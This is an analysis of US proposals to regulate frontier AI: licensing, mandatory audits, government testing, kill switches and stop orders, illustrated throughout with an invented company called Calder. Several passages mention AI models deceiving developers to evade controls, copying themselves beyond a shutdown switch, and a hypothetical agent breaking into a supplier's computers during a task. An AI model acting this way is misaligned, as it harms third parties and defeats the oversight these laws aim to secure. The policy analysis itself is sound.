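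## How would a license before release work?

Of the bills in Congress, Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December 2026, comes closest to requiring a license before release. The American AI Security Act would also make developers wait before release, but the wait would end if officials missed their deadline. The National AI Charter Act would license whole companies rather than single models, and the Sanders-Casar bill would suspend advanced AI work until a new department had set safety requirements. So far, there is little detail on what evidence a developer would need to get permission under any of these proposals.

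### The MONITOR Act

A new regulator in the Commerce Department would have to approve an advanced model before its release. Independent verification organizations, on which the FRONTIER Act also relies, would evaluate the model, and the government could block a dangerous one. This outline comes from Hashim and colleagues, who published their account the day after Schiff's announcement. It leaves out the terms that would determine how hard a license was to get and keep: the contents of an application, the standard for approval, the regulator's deadline, and the rules on conditions, revocation, appeals and penalties.

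Schiff had been arguing for federal oversight since at least September. His *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and called for a law requiring them at every AI company. According to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he told a technology summit in October that voluntary safeguards would not last because a company that puts safety first risks falling behind its rivals. This is a good argument for a rule that binds every competitor, but that rule could be a mandatory audit rather than a license.

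Schiff also objected to how the administration was already restricting models. In an August letter to senior officials, he and four other Democratic senators called its approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if a secret process could cut off American ones without notice, and they asked for a framework in statute (MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). A licensing law would address that complaint if it published its standard and set a deadline. Without these, officials would have much the same discretion as before, with a stronger legal basis for using it.

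The licensing standard matters most, and Congress has more than one to choose from. The July FRONTIER text would have auditors judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a licensing law used that test, Calder, the invented company whose outside biologists disagreed about its model, could argue that the model's value to medical research outweighed a disputed weapons risk. The law could instead set a fixed limit, for example that a model must not save a skilled attacker more than a certain amount of time. Calder's medical evidence would then be irrelevant, and with two of the three biologists against it, the company would probably lose. If the law only told officials to approve "safe" models, they would have to choose between these tests case by case.

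A licensing law also has to specify how much weight the private evaluation carries. If the regulator must accept a verification organization's finding, a private firm in effect grants the license. If the regulator can disagree, the developer has to convince both the organization and the regulator. In either case, a shortage of verification organizations would keep models from being released unless the law included a temporary arrangement. Under the July FRONTIER text, a shortage would only postpone the tougher audit.

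A regulator that could attach conditions to a license would not have to choose between blocking a release entirely and accepting an uncertain danger. It could let Calder supply hospitals and established laboratories while running more tests. The tiered license that four senators proposed in April 2024 would have allowed a limited release, and the Commerce Department improvised something similar in June when it let about 100 vetted organizations use Mythos 5.

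Revoking a license works best for a model that stays on the developer's servers, where the company can switch off access. It does little once the public has downloaded the weights. A sensible standard would require stronger evidence before an open release than before a paid service, because the regulator could not reverse a mistaken approval.

An appeal is also less useful to a license applicant than to a company contesting a fine. The December 2024 Senate bill gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to decide an appeal. Under the same rule, Calder's model would stay off the market during the appeal even if the company turned out to be right. Penalties would be simpler to impose, though, because prosecutors would need to prove only that a company released a covered model without approval, not that the model was dangerous.

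Another limit is timing. The approval requirement that Hashim and colleagues describe applies to release, although Schiff's announcement, as carried by Targeted News Service, promised oversight of the most advanced and dangerous AI "development". According to Common Dreams, Amodei's outline of 30 November would require a risk assessment earlier, before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally.

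### The American AI Security Act

The bill that Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced on 10 November would assign the review to the National Security Agency (NSA). The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Before first releasing a model, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plan. The developer would have to do the same before deploying a substantially modified version, according to MeriTalk.

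Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The lack of clearances is a strong objection, because a tester who cannot see classified information about weapons or cyberattacks may not know which of a model's answers are dangerous. Capacity is a weaker reason to prefer a government review, since the NSA would also have to find people to do the work, including biologists.

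The timetable is the most specific part of the bill. Suppose Calder hands over everything on 1 March and the 30-day review period starts that day. Reviewers begin with Calder's own results and soon find the disagreement among its biologists. They run new tests, which take longer than planned. By the last week of March, they must either finish with the evidence they have or take the further 30 days. The table shows three possible outcomes for the model, assuming Calder needs two weeks to make any changes the NSA recommends.

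| Day | NSA finishes in 30 days | NSA finishes in 60 days | NSA misses the final deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (1 March) | Calder hands over the model and its records | Calder hands over the model and its records | Calder hands over the model and its records |
| 30 (31 March) | The NSA recommends tighter limits on biology answers | The NSA extends the review | The NSA extends the review |
| 44 (14 April) | Calder has made the changes and releases the model | Testing continues | Testing continues |
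| 60 (30 April) | The model has been on sale for 16 days | The NSA recommends tighter limits | The NSA has not finished |
| 61 (1 May) | The model stays on sale | Calder begins the changes | Calder may release the model unchanged |
| 74 (14 May) | The model stays on sale | Calder releases the model | The model has been on sale for 13 days |
| 80 (20 May) | The model stays on sale | The model stays on sale | The NSA finishes and recommends tighter limits |

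If the NSA had no concerns, Calder could release the model as soon as the review ended, perhaps well before the end of March. If the agency neither finished nor extended the review by day 30, the company could presumably release it on day 31.

In the last column, the law stops requiring Calder to wait on 1 May, even though the model has not changed and two biologists still think it could help an attacker. No official has found them wrong. The NSA reaches the same view as the biologists 19 days after the public gets the model. MeriTalk describes no power to recall it, so officials might have to ask Calder to cooperate or use another law, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June.

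The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identified the same weakness in a different framework, which would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but let developers ship if it didn't finish in time. The institute concluded that such a requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep pace with every frontier release. CAISI could not block deployment under that framework. The American AI Security Act is stricter because the NSA could hold up a release, but only if it made its recommendations on time. That could be difficult, since several developers might submit models in the same month and each substantial modification would require another review.

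The deadline could also change how both sides behave. A reviewer running out of time might recommend sweeping limits on day 59, without good evidence for them, to avoid losing control of the release. A developer might answer questions slowly and let the clock run down. Drafters could prevent this delay by starting the clock only when the file is complete and pausing it while the agency waits for answers. But an agency that decides when a file is complete can also stretch 60 days into many more, which weakens the protection the deadline gives developers.

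The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, but MeriTalk's account of the bill gives no level of capability at which the agency should object. To earn approval, a developer would need to carry out the review's recommendations, which it would not see until the review was over. The Commerce Department's regulations could set a standard in advance, which developers could test against before applying. Loss of control is not on the reported list of subjects, so reviewers might consider a model's tendency to evade its operators only if they treated it as a cyber threat.

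According to MeriTalk's summary, deployment would "generally" depend on following the NSA's recommendations. The exceptions could matter a great deal, as could the scope of what the NSA may recommend. The agency would have a veto if it could recommend against releasing a model, but if it could only suggest safeguards, a developer willing to install them could always proceed.

### Licensing the company

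Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would require permission for AI companies themselves as well as for some of their products. She released it on 1 October as a legislative framework, so it has no bill text yet. Congress would decide whether an AI company valued at $1 billion or more could operate, and a new National AI Charter Authority would decide for smaller ones. Every charter would need fresh approval after ten years. The authority, funded by charter fees and advised by a bipartisan council of state attorneys general, would also oversee compliance and manage federal testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

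The framework follows the model of national bank oversight, except that the largest AI companies would need approval from Congress. The Comptroller of the Currency, a Treasury official, charters national banks without a congressional vote. If Congress had to approve AI companies by statute, each large company's charter would need a majority in both chambers and the president's signature. Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States this way, and the bank lost its federal charter in 1836 because President Andrew Jackson had vetoed the renewal, after a fight about the bank's political power at least as much as its soundness. AI companies could expect similar fights. They could also lose permission through gridlock, since a charter would presumably expire if its renewal never came to a vote.

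Many of the conditions have nothing to do with whether a model is dangerous. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both. Jayapal said, when asked, that Amazon Web Services would have to choose between its cloud infrastructure and its AI systems and sell the other (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). Chartered companies also could not take part in search or social media, which would seem to affect Google and Meta, or own retail, banking or pharmaceutical businesses. They would have to recognize unions and give board seats to a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a specialist in technical safety.

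Some of these rules could still help with safety. Each company would have an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board, and who could tell it about an alarming test result even if executives wanted to launch. Separating the owners of chips and data centers from the developers of models is mainly a competition measure. It might weaken a company's hold on the market, but a smaller developer without a cloud business could build an equally dangerous model.

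Executives would also have to certify safety and compliance under penalty of perjury every quarter during a ten-year charter. A cautious executive would want written evidence from the engineers before signing, which inspectors could use later. But perjury requires a person to swear to something they don't believe is true. Calder's chief executive could sincerely agree with the third biologist, certify the model as safe, and be wrong without committing perjury. Sworn statements therefore work better for facts the company knows, such as whether it ran a required test, than for predictions about what a model might enable.

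A developer would need federal approval for each high-risk system before release, in addition to its company charter. To get the charter, it would mostly have to show how it is owned, governed and run. To get approval for a high-risk system, it would have to demonstrate the system's safety in isolated government testing facilities. Broadband Breakfast doesn't report how favorable the test results must be. The framework doesn't define "AI company," so it is unclear whether a bank or hospital that builds its own models would need a charter.

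Former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan, who endorsed the framework, compared AI companies to banks, drug makers and nuclear operators, which must all meet public terms before doing business. The comparison supports requiring permission, but it helps less in deciding the terms. A bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a required ratio, while there is no agreed equivalent for a company that builds AI.

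Unlike a license for release, a charter would cover the months when Calder's engineers were using the model in-house. But revoking a charter is such a severe penalty that officials might rarely use it, since closing Calder over one disputed model would also stop its harmless products and put all its staff out of work. A regulator would probably rely on the framework's smaller penalties, which include civil fines and an emergency shutdown that federal inspectors could order.

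### Suspension first, then a permanent ban

The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar is the most restrictive of the four. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the bill, unveiled on 23 September, would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies developing advanced AI would have to suspend that work until regulators had established safety requirements, and superintelligence would be permanently illegal. A company that violated the law could be broken up and its executives could go to prison for decades, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Sanders plans to revive the bill when the new Congress convenes in January.

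During the suspension, developers couldn't get permission by submitting evidence, because there would be no requirements to meet. A department that doesn't exist yet would have to write them, and it would first need money, staff and a secretary. Even if it finished in the 180 days that the July FRONTIER text gives its own regulator for its main rules, Calder would stop work for about six months. If the department's leaders opposed the technology or struggled to agree, they could extend the suspension for years without refusing any developer permission. If the suspension covered safety research on advanced models, the bill would also delay some of the experiments that could inform the department's requirements.

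To comply with the permanent ban, a developer would need evidence that its system was not capable enough to count as superintelligence. TechRadar describes the banned class as AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions or could threaten humanity, while the sponsors' summary also covers systems that match human performance. Neither definition specifies which functions count or how to test them. Computers have long beaten people at particular tasks, as TechRadar notes, so regulators would have to decide when enough separate abilities add up to a breach. A company would also have reason to avoid tests that might show its model was too capable, even though a safety regulator should want those tests run.

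Sanders grants that the experts' fears may be misplaced but argues that Congress should act anyway because the possible catastrophe is so large. Amodei replies that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build the technology first and people would lose its benefits. He wants companies to meet mandatory safety thresholds before going further. OpenAI has described a similar approach, in which the limit on a model's intelligence would rise gradually as safety techniques improved.

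The worry about foreign rivals applies to any unilateral American limit, including a slow license, but it applies most to a permanent ban, which would give other countries unlimited time to catch up. Sanders's argument from uncertainty also supports the suspension better than the ban. If nobody yet knows whether these systems are safe, Congress could forbid them until someone does. A permanent ban requires the stronger claim that no future test could show that people can control a system more capable than themselves. Casar comes close to this claim when he calls for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". He may be right that current methods cannot show that such a system is controllable. But the bill would forbid the system even if later methods could, and a developer with convincing new evidence would have to persuade Congress to change the law.

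## How would mandatory outside audits work?

A mandatory audit, unlike a license, lets the developer decide whether to release a model. The main bill that would require audits is the FRONTIER Act. Three members of each party sponsored the July version, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and Representative Trahan revised the bill in November.

### A market for private regulators

The theory behind the bill's licensed auditors comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argued that legislatures and agencies lack the specialist knowledge to turn public goals into technical rules for AI, and that self-regulation doesn't hold companies accountable to the public. Under their plan, the government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to pursue them. AI companies would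 have to buy services from one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better methods.

Fathom, which promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs), says the idea is older. One of its staff wrote in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that they and their colleagues had developed the IVO model a decade before. Fathom has an interest in this account because it promotes the model. It welcomed the July bill as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers.

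The July bill adopts only part of the theory. Hadfield and Clark's private bodies would regulate companies, whereas an IVO would inspect a company and recommend changes but could not order them. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute, so methods can change as models do. That is an advantage, but it also means much of the standard would depend on the methods auditors propose and the official who approves them.

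### From the developer's plan to the auditor's report

The process starts with the developer's own safety framework. Under the July House text, a large developer would have a year after enactment to write, publish and start following one. The framework would have to explain how the company sets risk thresholds, how it tests models against them, and how the results affect its decisions to release a model or use it internally. It would also have to cover model weight security and incident response. The company would choose its own thresholds, subject to minimum requirements from a new regulator, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

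The Under Secretary would also license the IVOs. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors, and how it would keep up with new technology. Panels of experts on particular dangers could advise on whether to grant the license.

Each of the very largest developers would then hire a licensed IVO of its choice. The Under Secretary's rules would cover conflicts of interest and require IVOs to report their funding sources. The bill does not require developers to change auditors after a set number of years, so an IVO could depend on the same client indefinitely unless the regulator wrote a rule against it.

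Any competent outside firm could check each year whether a developer has followed its framework, and the firm would not need a license. The firm and the developer would not be allowed to have a financial interest in each other. The developer could pay for the check, but the payment could not depend on the result.

Both kinds of auditor would have access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably needed. The developer could make the yearly auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking or copying. It could restrict an IVO less, because its security measures would have to be reasonable and narrowly designed to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If those measures materially limited the IVO's work, the IVO would have to describe them in its report. Without that disclosure, readers might assume that an IVO that found no problems had looked everywhere.

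An IVO would report at least every six months and would have to send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This would make it harder for the developer to negotiate over the final report before the government sees it, though the bill does not forbid the IVO from sharing drafts.

Suppose Calder, the invented company from earlier sections, receives a critical report on 1 October. By 15 October, it must tell the IVO in writing what it has done or plans to do about each recommendation. The IVO then has a week to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough. By 31 October, Calder must send the main findings and that opinion to the Under Secretary, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can ask for the full version, but the public can't get it through a freedom of information request.

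### Passing one audit and failing the other

Suppose Calder promises in its framework not to release a model that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Calder gives the model to 40 volunteers with no scientific training and sets them a harmless task of similar difficulty. None of them finishes it, so Calder releases the model. Calder passes its yearly audit because the auditor confirms that the test took place, that Calder applied its published threshold, and that the right executive approved the release.

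The IVO must decide whether that threshold was good enough. Two of Calder's outside biologists were worried about skilled attackers, but the company tested the model only with beginners. The IVO must weigh that risk against the model's expected benefits. Suppose it expects the model to save five lives a year by speeding up medical research, and estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the model contributes to an attack killing 10,000 people. The expected loss is one life a year, so the model passes. But if accounting for skilled attackers raises that chance to 1 in 1,000, the expected loss becomes ten lives a year and the model fails. Calder can therefore fail the second audit even if it kept every promise in its framework.

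Nobody can measure such a probability directly, so two licensed IVOs could look at the same evidence and disagree. Congress would set the standard, the auditor would propose how to measure it, and the Under Secretary would approve the methods. The assessment would be stricter than a check against the company's own plan, but less predictable than a numerical limit set by the government.

The opposite could also happen if Calder had promised three rounds of testing and done only two, very thoroughly. The IVO might find its precautions adequate while the yearly auditor reported a breach. The July bill requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, so the missing round could lead to a fine, which would give careful companies a reason to promise less.

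A company could also loosen an existing framework, and it would have 30 days after a major change to publish its reasons. Calder could lower a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later.

### What follows a bad report

The July bill would punish a company more directly for breaking its own promises than for having an inadequate plan. A very large developer could also face fines if it failed to hire an IVO, denied it access, missed a required response or misrepresented what it had done. Failing the assessment and rejecting the IVO's recommendations are not listed as violations. Calder could reply on 15 October that it planned to change nothing, receive a highly critical opinion a week later, and still meet its obligations by sending that opinion to the government.

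The Under Secretary might be able to close this gap by regulation. The bill calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but that phrase appears among the rules for IVOs, so it may apply only to auditors. The Under Secretary could also order another assessment to check whether Calder had fixed the problem. Unless the danger was imminent enough for a stop order, officials would have to rely mostly on publicity. Even then, Calder could redact trade secrets and details of its safety measures from the public report.

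State attorneys general who opted in would receive the reports and could sue over violations if the federal government did not. If the US Attorney General later sued over the same violation, the state's case would be put on hold. A state could not use these lawsuits to impose a stricter safety standard, because it would be enforcing the same duties as the federal government.

The bill also protects auditors from most lawsuits. After a catastrophe, people could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by its willful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. They could not sue it for property damage, however large. Without this protection, firms might refuse to do audits, since a single disaster could cost an auditor far more than it is worth. But the protection also removes a financial reason for auditors to be careful.

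The bill relies on the threat of losing a license instead. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its license if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. That gives auditors a reason to report what they find, though it may also encourage them to protect themselves by filling their reports with minor recommendations.

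### How the design changed

Under the June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (US House of Representatives, 2026), a single licensed IVO would have performed both checks at each large developer. The July bill separated the checks and required an IVO only for the largest companies. Medium-sized frontier developers would therefore face less scrutiny than under the June draft.

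| | June discussion draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses IVOs | CAISI | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| How often | Twice a year | Yearly for the framework check; at least every six months for the IVO assessment |
| What auditors check | Compliance with the framework and the law, and whether safeguards are adequate | Compliance with the framework in one audit, adequacy of safeguards in the other |
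| Access | Unredacted records, staff and systems, with narrow security limits | The same for IVOs; developers can restrict the yearly auditor more |
| Conflicts of interest | CAISI writes the rules; IVOs must show independence from the industry | The Under Secretary writes similar rules for IVOs; the yearly auditor and developer can have no financial interest in each other |
| Publication | CAISI publishes combined findings | Developers publish redacted reports within 30 days |
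| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fines | $1 million per violation per day | The same, but $10 million for violating an emergency order |
| Power to block a model | None in the audit provisions | The Commerce Secretary can suspend a model over an imminent catastrophic risk |

Some of the July changes fixed problems in the June draft. That draft required companies to hire a licensed IVO within a year of enactment, even if CAISI had not yet licensed any. An auditor could also lose its license because a client had ignored its advice. Another clause barred governments from regulating companies using information those companies had given CAISI. A developer could have argued that this covered its audit records, although another part of the draft required CAISI to refer audit problems to the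 Attorney General.

The change to emergency referrals was more important. Under the June draft, an IVO had to alert the Attorney General within seven days if a developer's violation of the audit law created an imminent catastrophic risk. That requirement would not have covered a developer that followed every rule and still built a dangerous model. The July bill bases the referral on the model's danger, shortens the deadline, and directs the referral to the Commerce Secretary, who can act on it.

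The June audit provisions would also have expired three years after enactment. Since the first audit was due after one year, Congress would have had about two years of results before deciding whether to renew the provisions. The July bill has no expiry date.

Representative Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, said in a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the improvements came from the advice of researchers, experts and civil society groups. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, praised the July bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. That praise is fair for the very largest developers, whose audit results would become public, but less so for companies that would have faced an IVO under the June draft and would now have only the yearly check.

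The July bill would require faster incident reporting than the June draft, but its definition of an incident is narrower in one respect. The June draft counted any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures as a critical safety incident, which would probably have included the jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5. The July bill dropped that category, so a jailbreak that caused no catastrophic harm might not need reporting. It also added cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

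According to a Politico report summarized by Lau and colleagues, Trahan's November revision would expand incident reporting again, add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, and leave stricter state laws in place. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. The summary does not give new audit intervals, deadlines or fines, so the July figures may not apply to the revised version.

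The recursive self-improvement requirements could fill a gap. The July bill has IVOs assess the dangers of internal use and requires large developers to send the government a summary of those dangers every three months. But both duties depend on the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. If Calder let its current model do most of the work of designing the next one, and saw no foreseeable danger of mass casualties, it might have little to report. A specific duty to disclose this practice could make Calder reveal it anyway. An auditor could then check, for example, how many of the model's changes to the training code a person had reviewed.

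How much this would add depends on the definition, which could be broad enough to cover ordinary coding assistants or so narrow that it misses a company where a single employee approves whatever the models propose.

### Three releases and two reports a year

Suppose Calder is large enough to need an IVO and releases three models a year, after using each one internally for two months. The IVO issues reports on 31 March and 30 September and finishes its inspections a month before each report. The table shows the earliest report that could cover each model.

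| Model | Internal use begins | Public release | Inspections end | IVO reports | Days in public use before the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 November | 15 January | 28 February | 31 March | 75 |
| Second | 15 March | 15 May | 31 August | 30 September | 138 |
| Third | 15 July | 15 September | 31 August | 30 September | 15 |

All three models reach users before the IVO reports on them. The gap is shortest for the third because the IVO can inspect it while Calder's engineers are using it internally. If the IVO waited until its next round of inspections to examine that model, the public would have it for 197 days before the March report. Readers outside the government might wait another month for the redacted version. The June draft would have allowed the same delays without requiring Calder to publish the reports.

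An audit of one model can still make the next one safer, because the IVO judges the process Calder uses for all its models. If the IVO finds in its March report that testing only with beginners is inadequate, Calder must respond by 14 April and the IVO must give its opinion by 21 April. If Calder accepts the recommendation, it then has more than three weeks to test the second model with trained biologists before releasing it on 15 May.

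The IVO can also report a problem between regular reports. Suppose it decides on 10 August that a new ability in the third model invalidates the IVO's earlier favorable finding. It must tell Calder and the Under Secretary by 17 August. Calder has until 24 August to tell the IVO how it will respond, and the IVO has until 31 August to judge that response. The Under Secretary must receive both the response and the judgment by 7 September, eight days before the planned release. Even if the IVO finds the response inadequate, Calder can release the model on 15 September unless the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order.

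## How would government testing and stop orders work?

Under the July FRONTIER text, auditors could criticize a model, but only an emergency order could keep it off the market. Four other proposals would also let a developer go ahead unless the government steps in, but they differ on who would step in and how much proof that would take. The SAFE AI Act would rely on government testers and the Commerce Secretary, and the AI Kill Switch Act would rely on the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). A plan that three senators discussed in September 2026 would let the government block a model and let the company challenge the decision in court. Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to get a court order before it could block a model.

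### Government testers inside the company

Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act in early December. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before internal or external deployment, according to Hashim and colleagues. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government. Developers would also need safety frameworks and would have to report incidents, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs said when it released the earlier outline on 19 November.

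Calder, the invented company from earlier sections, began using its model internally in January and wanted to release it in April. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test the model before each step. The second test matters because Calder could change the model a great deal in three months by training it further or giving it new tools. Evaluators already working at Calder could also learn that its biologists disagreed, and ask why nobody had run a second round of tests. Under the July FRONTIER text, an auditor did not find that omission until October.

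The outcome would be less clear if the evaluators were still testing in April. If the law made Calder wait for a finished test, the SAFE AI Act would work much like a license, and a shortage of evaluators would delay releases. If Calder only had to give the evaluators a fair chance to test, it could release the model before they finished. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act, not the SAFE AI Act, as the licensing bill, so Calder probably wouldn't need formal approval. But if its model had failed the government's standard, Calder would break the law by deploying it, even if no official had ordered it to stop.

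Who has the burden of proof would depend on which part of the bill officials used. Maloy said companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, which puts the burden on the developer. The government usually has the burden when it uses a power to block a model.

### Blocks, emergency orders and lawsuits

The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed "unacceptably dangerous" (Hashim and colleagues) and would have emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Jacobs). The two powers would cover different cases. If Calder's model could help a skilled attacker who would still need a year to build a weapon, the danger might be unacceptable but not immediate. The Secretary could then block the release but might have no grounds for an emergency order.

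Failing a test might not be enough to block a model's internal use. The evaluators would test a model before Calder's own engineers used it, but Hashim and colleagues mention only a power to block release. If the final text kept that limit, the evaluators could fail the model in January and the Secretary would still have to prove an immediate danger to stop Calder from using it. Without that proof, officials could seek civil penalties for breaking the standard, but that would take longer. The sponsors promise due process, but their announcement gives no deadline for a hearing and no limit on how long an order could last. The July FRONTIER text specifies both a hearing and time limits.

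The emergency power would begin almost as soon as the bill became law, while most other provisions would take effect 18 months later. In the meantime, the Secretary could order a company to halt a model but would have no evaluators inside the company to identify dangerous models. The Secretary would have to rely on voluntary testing by CAISI, on whistleblowers and on the companies themselves.

Hashim and colleagues call this wait the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. Some delay is hard to avoid because the government must first write standards and hire evaluators. But incident reporting needs neither, so Congress could require it much earlier.

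The draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose a customer asks Calder's AI agent to find cheap laboratory supplies, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computers to read its price list. The supplier spends $2 million on repairs. In an ordinary negligence case, the supplier would have to prove that Calder was careless, which is difficult from outside the company. If the SAFE AI Act made Calder liable even if it had been careful, the supplier would only have to prove that the agent caused the damage and what the repairs cost. Hashim and colleagues call the liability rules "ambitious" but don't specify which standard applies.

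Under either standard, people could recover money for harms much too small to justify an emergency order. Liability would do less to prevent the largest catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. It is also slow, since a court might take years to decide whether Calder owed the supplier anything.

### A shutdown order from Homeland Security

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is narrower. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would require companies with the most powerful commercial systems to keep a working way to suspend them or shut them down, which could include cutting off users, WLRN reported. DHS would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

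A company would have 15 days to tell DHS about a covered incident. After consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, DHS could order the company to slow the system or shut it down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) lists loss of control among the emergencies that would justify an order. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, would write the detailed rules on which companies, models and incidents the bill covers.

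A company could owe up to $2 million a day for lacking a working kill switch and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. For a company at that minimum, 25 days of the larger fine would equal a year's revenue from the system. The largest developers could afford the fine for much longer, so officials might still need a court to force them to comply.

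Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, argued that no current law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems when something goes wrong. The bill would provide that guarantee for models that run on a company's own servers. A shutdown switch on those servers would not stop a copy that someone had stolen or that the model had made elsewhere.

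DHS would also depend heavily on the companies for information. Based on descriptions in Broadband Breakfast and Roll Call, the bill gives the department no testers, and its 15-day reporting deadline is slow for an emergency. The July FRONTIER text would require reports within 72 hours. Lieu could shorten the deadline without changing the rest of the bill.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress starts on 3 January. If that fails, he will be in a better position to revive it, because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post.

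### What the Senate negotiators discussed

Three senators were working on a separate bill in September: John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. They had published no text, so the details come from Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks, who spoke to Reuters. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed their accounts.

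Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The senators were also debating whether to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

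A duty of care concerns how carefully a company behaved, whereas a power to block concerns how dangerous its model is. Calder could meet its duty of care by consulting the relevant experts and running every sensible test, and still end up with a model that could help an attacker. The government could then have good reason to block the release. Calder could also breach its duty by doing almost no testing, yet have a harmless model that the government has no good reason to block.

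The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz had said the talks were about catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, where government experts have an advantage because much of the relevant knowledge is classified.

On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported a dispute over how far the bill should go. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz and Klobuchar had ruled out committee action before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said a committee vote would have to wait for the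 lame-duck session.

In November, after Republicans had lost their Senate majority, Cruz told reporters that bipartisan conversations about next year had already started and that he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Democrats will control the committees by then and may want a stronger bill. They may also move the work to a different committee. Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee on AI, which Cruz said "makes no sense". Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, had not taken a position on a joint AI committee, Lau and colleagues reported.

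### Anthropic's draft and the federal judge

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, also gives the courts a role, but the government would have to sue first. Calder's model would stay available until the Commerce Department won its case, whereas under the Senate plan it would presumably stay off the market while the company challenged a block.

The process could start with an outside evaluator. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment, CNA reported.

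The Commerce Department would then have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that a federal court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. To win, the department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control would kill or seriously injure over 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, the threshold used in the July FRONTIER text. According to Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, officials would also have to show that no alternative would prevent the disaster.

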